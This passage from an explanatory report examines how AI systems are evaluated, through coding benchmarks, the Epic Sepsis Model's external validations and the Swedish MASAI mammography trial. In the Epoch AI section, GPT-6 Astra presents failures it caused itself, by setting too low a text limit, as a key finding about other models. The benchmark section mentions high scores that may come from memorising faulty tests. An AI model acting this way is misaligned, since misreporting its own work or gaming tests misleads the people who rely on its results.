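Benchmarks are far cheaper than trials because they need no volunteers. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for coding. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each derived from a real report of a bug or missing feature. A model's solution counts as correct if the altered program passes a set of tests.

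OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training (contamination), and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them.

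That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A higher score near that ceiling might mean only that a model had memorized what a faulty test required. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

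Even a perfect test checks only what a program does when it runs. A project's maintainers also have to read the code and change it later, so they may reject a solution that works.

### Changes that a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed a benchmark around this decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Others, such as readability, only affect the score.

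In one task, the model has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. Users would see the right message, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer classed this fault as a blocker. The benchmark also runs the tests the model wrote on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

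Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. The scores of all six models that Cognition compared fell, but by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
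| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, was less than five points behind the leader on the older version and is more than 20 points behind on the new one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands. SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra 92.8% to 89.9% on version 2.1, but on version 4 it scored 27.3% and Astra scored 57.9%. A buyer who saw only the results from the easier version 2.1 would have thought the two models about equal.

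In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the company's comparison. The score is an average of the marks given to each solution, not the percentage of solutions fit to merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all can still lose marks on the other criteria. For example, a model that clears the blockers in 60% of its attempts and earns an average of 82% on those scores 49%. The share of acceptable solutions is therefore at least as high as the score, and probably higher. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the model's success rate on a programmer's routine work could be higher.

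However, automatic tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers who wrote the criteria, judge each solution. The score is therefore still a proxy for the maintainers' decision, although a closer one than tests alone.

Private code may be harder for models than open-source code, which they could have seen in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best of eight combinations of model and software, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at tasks from companies' private projects. But there were only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each, and repeating one task reveals little about performance on others, so the standard error could be as large as 15 percentage points.

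### How checking uses up the time saved

Whether a tool that succeeds around 50% of the time saves work depends on how long its solutions take to check. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand, half of the tool's solutions are acceptable, and the developer does the task by hand when a solution is not.

- If prompting and checking take 30 minutes, the average task takes 1.5 hours, a saving of 25%.
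- If they take an hour, the average is two hours and the tool saves nothing.
- If they take 90 minutes, the average is 2.5 hours and the tool makes the developer 25% slower.

A coding assistant saves time only if prompting it and checking its output take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. A benchmark measures at most the success rate. People who know the code well work faster by hand, so they have less to gain unless they can also check the output faster. This fits METR's 2025 result.

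### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models' work would be good enough to accept from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tests, which used tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Each task had a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

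Hong and colleagues call 65% a failure because Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or returned it for revision. The missing items can also be the most important. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone using that report would have had to catch the mistake first.

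Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. An employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either. Models with different strengths can get similar combined scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but three points behind on its software engineering part. The 17-point gap in November comes from one organisation's tasks, however, and another employer might find a different gap.

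Epoch also found tasks where AI could save its staff work. It dropped a simple chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models already do well keeps down the average score, which therefore understates how much of the work AI can do. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor.

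AI agents have also improved rapidly at freelance work, from a low start. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, in which human judges compared the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent equalled or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

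### Output, review and defects in companies

Companies' own records cover far more people than any of these tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. By May 2026 the data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing changes, the bugs per developer and the incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than their output.

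Some of these increases could have happened without the code getting worse. Bugs per developer should rise if each developer writes more code of the same quality. A rise in incidents per proposed change is more worrying, although the changes may also have become larger. The teams may still have saved time overall despite the faster growth in review time. If a team spends 100 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it, cutting writing time by 20% and doubling review time still saves 10 hours. The records also have no randomly chosen group without AI, so other changes at these companies may have contributed to the increases.

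The review also describes an internal study at Anthropic, whose engineers reported a large gain and merged more changes per day. Merged changes have passed the company's code review, but their number still measures volume. The review contains at least one mistake. It says METR's estimate for the returning developers was essentially unchanged in the second trial, when it had gone from a slowdown to a speed-up.

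A company that wants to test a coding assistant itself could require that, on tasks it lists in advance, total hours of human work fall by at least 10%, including review and three months of repairs, and that incidents per merged change not rise. It could give a new tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, so that nobody has to give up a tool they already use.

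## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals that did not build it

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want software that warns staff in time. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model uses each patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100, usually every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

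Epic developed the model on data from three healthcare organisations. Every other hospital had to either trust that the model would work as well on its own patients or do an external validation, which means testing the model on patients from a place that had no part in building it.

### The developer's figures and Michigan's

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the University of Michigan got 0.63 when they tested the model on their own hospital's patients. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis,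 which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

Epic and Michigan had defined sepsis differently, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh considered this definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

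The Michigan researchers also looked at how often an alert could have changed a patient's care. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients to find one of these 183.

### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and enters an order for antibiotics in the patient's record at 10:00. The model's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation that accepts any score from before 11:00 credits the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor learned nothing from it. This problem is called label leakage, where a model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. The first version of the Epic model did use antibiotics as an input.

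Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They kept the model and its threshold of 6 the same and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
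| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before clinicians had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians counted as having "begun to act" once they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, they did so before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An AUROC of 0.47 means that the model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians began to act.

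Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from having less information early in a stay, not from leakage. The records of sepsis patients held a median of 22 orders when clinicians first acted and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, which don't depend on doctors' current orders. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough guide, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task of predicting earlier, and the rest from its dependence on what doctors had already done.

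The last row of the table is also a strict test, because an alert that comes after the first order for a lactate test or blood culture may still help a doctor who is undecided. Doctors order these tests for many patients whom they only want to check.

### When the patients change

The model's performance varied widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the first version and got an average AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Two of the three studies covered overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital, so they are not fully independent. The third covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12% of patients.

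A hospital's mix of patients can also change over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

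This was a distribution shift, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker, and many may have needed an alert. Staff still had 43% more alerts to handle when they were already under strain, and their response procedures were designed for bacterial infections rather than a virus.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To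 compare the health systems fairly, the researchers used the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60% at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
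| Alerts for each one that sepsis follows within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Leakage was also a much smaller problem for the new version. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

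A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases if it adopted Emory's threshold. Adjusting the model locally did not make its scores comparable across hospitals.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than ones that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which treats more complicated patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern within one Massachusetts health system. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards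 and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients look ill.

The exclusions in the last row make the sensitivity look better than it was. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to only about 42% of all cases.

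### One prediction per visit, or one every 15 minutes

Michigan's positive predictive value of 13% implies about eight alerts per sepsis case, but the row below it in the table gives 35. The 13% comes from counting each visit as one prediction, correct if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. The 35 comes from evaluating every score separately and counting an alert as correct only if sepsis begins within 12 hours.

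A patient's score might cross the threshold two hours after arrival and again at 20 hours, with sepsis developing at 24 hours. Counting by visit gives one success. Counting by score gives a success for the later alert and a false alarm for the early one, because sepsis was still 22 hours away. If another patient has ten high scores and never develops sepsis, counting by visit gives one false alarm, while counting by score gives ten.

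Longer stays also produce more scores, and each score is another chance to cross the threshold by luck, just as each extra experiment at Booking.com was another chance of a false success. Michigan's patients had a median of 93 scores and MetroHealth's had 11, which may be one reason why Michigan's AUROC per visit was lower.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model both per stay and per score on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Per score, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual per-stay method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they counted only the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which discarded any earlier false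 alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients left within five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm.

Their figure of 0.62 comes from an unusually hard test. They compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not improve the model's result. The hospitals had also not adjusted the model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues, who pooled scores from all hours, got between 0.75 and 0.86 for predicting sepsis within four hours.

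The right method depends on what the alert is for. If it adds a patient to a list that a doctor reviews once a day, scoring per visit is reasonable. If it interrupts a nurse, scoring per alert is closer to the nurse's experience. Checking 35 alerts at five minutes each takes almost three hours.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false. Muting can also suppress a correct alert. If a nurse dismisses a false alarm at hour 2 and sepsis begins at hour 9, an eight-hour mute blocks any warning in between. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per score fell to 0.53.

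### Errors in different groups

Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, white and non-Hispanic patients. They found that the AUROC varied with how common sepsis was in a group, with no major exceptions.

An AUROC does not show how a model's errors differ between patient groups at the threshold the hospital uses. Tuttle and colleagues report error rates by age and race at a threshold of 25. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. The model missed sepsis much more often in the younger group, although that group had only 54 cases. Sensitivity varied less by race, from 57% to 63%.

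Both audits counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so neither could identify cases that clinicians missed. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, those cases enter the data as patients without sepsis, and a model that also misses them appears to be correct.

### Weighing cases found against false alarms

Comparing hospitals by AUROC leaves out how common sepsis is and how much a false alarm costs. Net benefit includes both:

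> Net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the harm of one missed case. A hospital that considers a missed case as bad as nine false alarms sets w at 1/9. The results below apply that weight to the four health systems, using the sepsis rates and error rates that Wong and colleagues found at 60% sensitivity.

| Per 1,000 visits | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
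|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 24.6 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 10.8 |
| False alarms | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| False alarms ÷ 9 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Net benefit per visit | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

A net benefit of 0.006 is equivalent to finding six cases per 1,000 visits with no false alarms. Michigan and MetroHealth have the same net benefit, although their AUROCs are 0.82 and 0.92. The model separates patients with and without sepsis much better at MetroHealth, but sepsis is less than half as common there, so there are fewer cases to find. Oregon has the highest net benefit but only the third-best AUROC.

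The ranking depends on how much weight a missed case is given relative to a false alarm. If a missed case is only as bad as five false alarms, the net benefit falls to −0.008 at Michigan, which would then do better with no alerts, but stays positive at MetroHealth, at 0.003. Hospital managers therefore have to agree on a weight before they can judge whether the model is good enough. Dutta and colleagues repeated the calculation with a range of weights and found a benefit only where false alarms were given little weight.

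Net benefit also counts every flagged sepsis case as a gain. In the 2021 Michigan validation, counting all 843 flagged cases gives a net benefit of 0.004 when each false alarm is weighted at 1/9. Net benefit falls to −0.013 if only the 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics count as gains.

### Whether alerts help patients

An alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to act sooner and the earlier treatment makes a difference. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed four studies of sepsis alerts in use. The two randomised studies both measured how quickly patients got antibiotics.

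Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis in one US emergency department to standard care or to an alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the standard-care group. Over the next 28 days, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care. Because patients were assigned at random, the alert and the message together probably caused these differences, but the trial can't show what effect the alert would have had without the pharmacist.

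Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) compared a machine-learning alert with an older rule-based one in a Thai emergency department, randomising shifts rather than patients. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4% (p = 0.04), but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. A simple test that treats all 574 patients as independent gives the same p-value, but patients on the same shift share staff, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

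Time to antibiotics is a proxy metric for survival, and neither trial was big enough to measure survival. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% takes about 3,600 patients per group, by the sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments, and these trials had around 300.

The reports of fewer deaths come from larger studies without randomisation. One studied TREWS, an alert system that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may respond fastest when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway. Taj and colleagues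 judged the risk of bias serious.

Two emergency departments began using COMPOSER, a system that alerts nurses. The death rate from sepsis was then 1.9 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) than a statistical model predicted from the period before. This design compares care with and without the system, but anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the difference. Antibiotics came sooner only where the nurse responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor at once, which supports a real effect.

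Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead if alerts change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out this weakness in a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which found 44% lower odds of death after the original Epic model's alerts began but identified sepsis from billing codes. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die before the alerts begin. The alerts then prompt doctors to record sepsis in 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, even though the alerts saved no one.

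These results may not hold for the second version of Epic's model. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths, and Dutta and colleagues did not show the scores to clinicians.

### Savings that might have happened anyway

Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, estimated the financial value of a different system, BIAlert-Sepsis, at a hospital in Spain. They compared 6,168 patients from 2011 to early 2019 with 1,871 from after the system's introduction, excluding the pandemic. The average cost per admission fell 7%, from €26,517 to €24,630. From such savings they projected a net gain of €3.55 million over five years, a return of 528%.

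Costs were already falling by €129 per quarter before the system was introduced. The typical patient in the later group came about seven years after the typical patient in the earlier one. If the old trend had continued, costs would have fallen by about €3,600, nearly twice the observed €1,887. The pandemic pushed costs up in between, so the system may still have helped, but the simple comparison between the two groups is weak evidence of its effect.

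Giglio and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in costs when the system was introduced, and estimated a drop of €1,550 per patient, with an interval from a fall of €3,125 to a rise of €24. Costs fell most steeply after the pandemic, when the hospital was also returning to normal. Their main estimate, a 26% saving after statistical adjustment, comes from a model in which costs otherwise rise by 4.7% a year, although they were falling before 2019.

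A hospital would not save all of these euros either. The study priced each day in hospital at a standard rate that includes staff and buildings, which the hospital still pays for when a bed is empty. Giglio and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

### A requirement for one hospital

A hospital that wants a robust sepsis model has to specify what the model must be robust to: the hospital's own patients, definition of sepsis and staff habits. The definition alone changes the results considerably. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits and compared the same scores with three official definitions. Sepsis was present in 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of visits under the three definitions, and the AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. The AUROC was highest under the definition that the fewest visits met, but only 7% of flagged patients had sepsis by that definition.

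A requirement might read as follows:

> The hospital runs the model for three months with alerts off, on all adults in its emergency department and wards, and defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. It sets the alert threshold on the first month's data and tests it on the other two months. Only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics or a blood culture count. The model must flag more than 40% of all sepsis cases, including patients for whom it had no usable score, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 40%. There must be no more than nine false alerts for every alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The hospital reports missed cases and false alerts by age, sex and ethnicity, and its medical director must approve any large difference between groups. If the model fails, the alerts stay off.

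With 400 sepsis cases in the test, the interval extends about 5 percentage points on either side, so the model would have to flag at least 45% of those cases. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, the test would need about 13,000 visits to include 400 cases.

The weight of 1/9 sets a limit of nine false alerts for each true one. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues would meet this limit if it were counted per visit. It is counted per alert here, and at 60% sensitivity none of them would meet it, since they had between 20 and 34 false alerts for each true one. They would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases, or decide that a missed case is worth more than nine false alerts.

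The model is harder to evaluate once its alerts are switched on, because they change what clinicians do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts concern real cases. If prompt treatment stops five of those patients from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis, the positive predictive value drops to 15% because the alerts worked. Alerts can also raise the value by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are both part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If ten of the 80 patients with false alarms then meet the definition, the value rises to 30% although the model is no better. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect less likely, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

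After launch, the hospital should therefore also track outcomes that don't depend on who gets a diagnosis of sepsis, such as deaths among all emergency admissions and total antibiotic use. It could introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order, so that for some months it can compare wards with and without them.

A hospital also needs a rule for pausing the alerts. If the 24 hospitals in the pandemic study had agreed to review the model whenever the share of patients with an alert rose by half, from 9% to 13.5%, their combined figures would have triggered a review in the week that began 14 days after the first COVID-19 case. Michigan relied on its nurses' complaints and paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

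## The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Breast screening programmes use mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, to look for cancer in women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because a single reader misses more cancers. But radiologists are scarce, and earlier studies had found that software could detect cancer about as accurately as an average breast radiologist. Before a screening service lets software replace some of the second readings, it needs to know whether more cancers will be missed.

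The trials of sepsis alerts were too small to measure such outcomes. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The researchers then followed them for two years to count the cancers that screening had not found.

### One radiologist or two

Four screening sites in southwest Sweden recruited the women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were expected to be about a tenth of the total.

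The radiologists saw the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas, then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. By default, they were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, so they may have read more carefully when they knew nobody else would check an image.

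### Why the trial counted cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, which in Sweden is usually 18 months to two years after the last. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes interval cancers as typically more aggressive than other breast cancers.

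The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists the interval-cancer rate as the primary outcome and nine secondary outcomes, including cancers detected, false positives, the number of readings and cost-effectiveness. The trial would succeed if the interval-cancer rate with AI was "not more than 20% larger" than without it. AI-supported screening would count as superior only if its rate was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount. The researchers last updated the registration almost two years before they published the final results, so they could not have chosen the limit to fit those results.

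The number of cancers found at screening would have been a quicker measure, but a program can raise that number without helping anyone by finding more cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms. The interval-cancer rate falls only if screening finds cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed within about two years.

### The results

The researchers first checked that AI-supported screening was safe, by making sure that it did not reduce cancer detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and needed 44.3% fewer readings. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

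*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reported the interval cancers. The table converts their counts into rates.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
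|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Women recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group and 76 more cancers found at screening, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

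Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% in the control group. Nobody knows how many women with normal mammograms have cancer, so the trial counted interval cancers as the missed cases. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers and 82 more appeared later, so they found 80.5% of the 420. In the control group, they found 262 and 93 more appeared later.

Sensitivity also rises when screening finds harmless cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. The significant improvement in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is therefore weaker evidence of a benefit to patients than it appears, and the difference in interval cancers needs a separate test.

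### Testing for "not much worse"

A non-inferiority test looks for evidence that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount. In MASAI it worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose a margin, which is the largest deterioration they would accept. They allowed 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20.
2. They took as their starting assumption that AI-supported screening was worse by at least this much. The data had to provide evidence against that.
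3. They divided the interval-cancer rate with AI by the rate without it. The ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers.
4. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.
5. They compared the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

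The interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, so the precision depends on 175 cancers far more than on 106,000 women. With the same data, a different margin could have changed the verdict:

| Margin | Extra interval cancers allowed per 100,000 women | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | Not shown |
| 15% | 26 | Not shown |
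| 20% (the trial's margin) | 35 | Yes |
| 25% | 44 | Yes |

The trial passed narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21, and the trial would have missed its margin. That would have left the question open, because missing the margin would not have shown that the AI method was worse. Some non-inferiority trials instead use a 90% interval, which here would end at about 1.13 and also satisfy a 15% margin.

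### "Not significant" and "no effect"

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.41 when testing whether the two rates are equal). Testing whether AI-supported screening is at least 20% worse gives a p-value of about 0.02. The 175 cancers are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces interval cancers, but fairly good evidence that it does not increase them by 20% or more.

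The trial did not show a significant fall in interval cancers, although Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, wrote of "significant decreases in interval breast cancer rates". Nor did it show that AI has no effect on them, because the confidence interval includes a reduction of a third. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was too small to show superiority, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A trial would need about 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, by the sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments.

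A result of "not much worse" can still give a screening service good reason to adopt the system, because AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings. The service gains even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. For every 100,000 women, it would save about 92,000 readings and find about 140 more cancers at screening. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, but there could be up to 32 more than without AI.

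The case for adoption therefore depends on judging this exchange acceptable. The registration explains the margin only as a balance between interval cancers and workload. A health service that considers 32 extra interval cancers too many could reasonably ask for a larger trial. Gommers and colleagues concluded that services may consider adopting the method, and many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt it.

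### Readings, hours and euros

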